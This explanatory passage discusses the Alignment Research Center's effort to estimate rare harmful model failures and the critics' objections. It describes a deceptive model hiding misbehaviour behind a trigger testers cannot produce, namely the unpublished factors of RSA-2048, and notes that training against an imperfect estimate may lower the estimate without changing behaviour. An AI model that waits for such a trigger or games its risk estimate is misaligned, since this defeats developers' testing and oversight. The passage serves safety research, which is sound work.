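Some alignment researchers doubt that the wider project can succeed. One objection is that a model's internals do not contain all the information that determines how often it fails. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untruthful, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Treating the properties as independent gives an estimated failure rate of eight in a trillion. But if they always occurred together, the true rate would be two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on how people write, and the model may contain no information about it.

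The Alignment Research Center answers that an estimate only has to use all the information available to the model and its training process. This standard is reasonable for deliberate misbehaviour, because a system that waits for an opportunity must have some way to recognise one. It is less convincing for accidental failures, since a model need not contain any information about how often users will set them off. Sceptics also find it unclear what it means for a training process to have information, and so how anyone could check that an estimate meets the standard.

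The calculation may be too hard for realistic outputs. Suppose we want the probability that a chatbot, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes a long reply that ends in a particular threat. A vast number of stories could lead to that threat, and a useful method would have to add up their probabilities without generating them. If the chatbot can search the internet, the probability also depends on what it finds.

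An estimate of rare harm may not need to be as accurate for training as for forecasting, because it only has to fall when the model becomes safer. Even some sceptics think that simple versions of this approach could improve on ordinary adversarial training. But training a model to lower an imperfect estimate may reduce the estimate without changing the behaviour. The same can happen with a reward model, but in that case developers can at least notice the problem by reading the outputs.

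The hardest case is a trigger testers cannot produce. A deceptive system could wait for the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The system could easily check them by multiplication, but any input distribution that testers could write today would give the correct factors a probability of less than one in $10^{300}$. The estimated risk would be so small that training would have practically no effect on the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its current methods would miss a trigger of this kind. It hopes to build estimates that account for whatever the system expects to encounter, but it has no working method yet.
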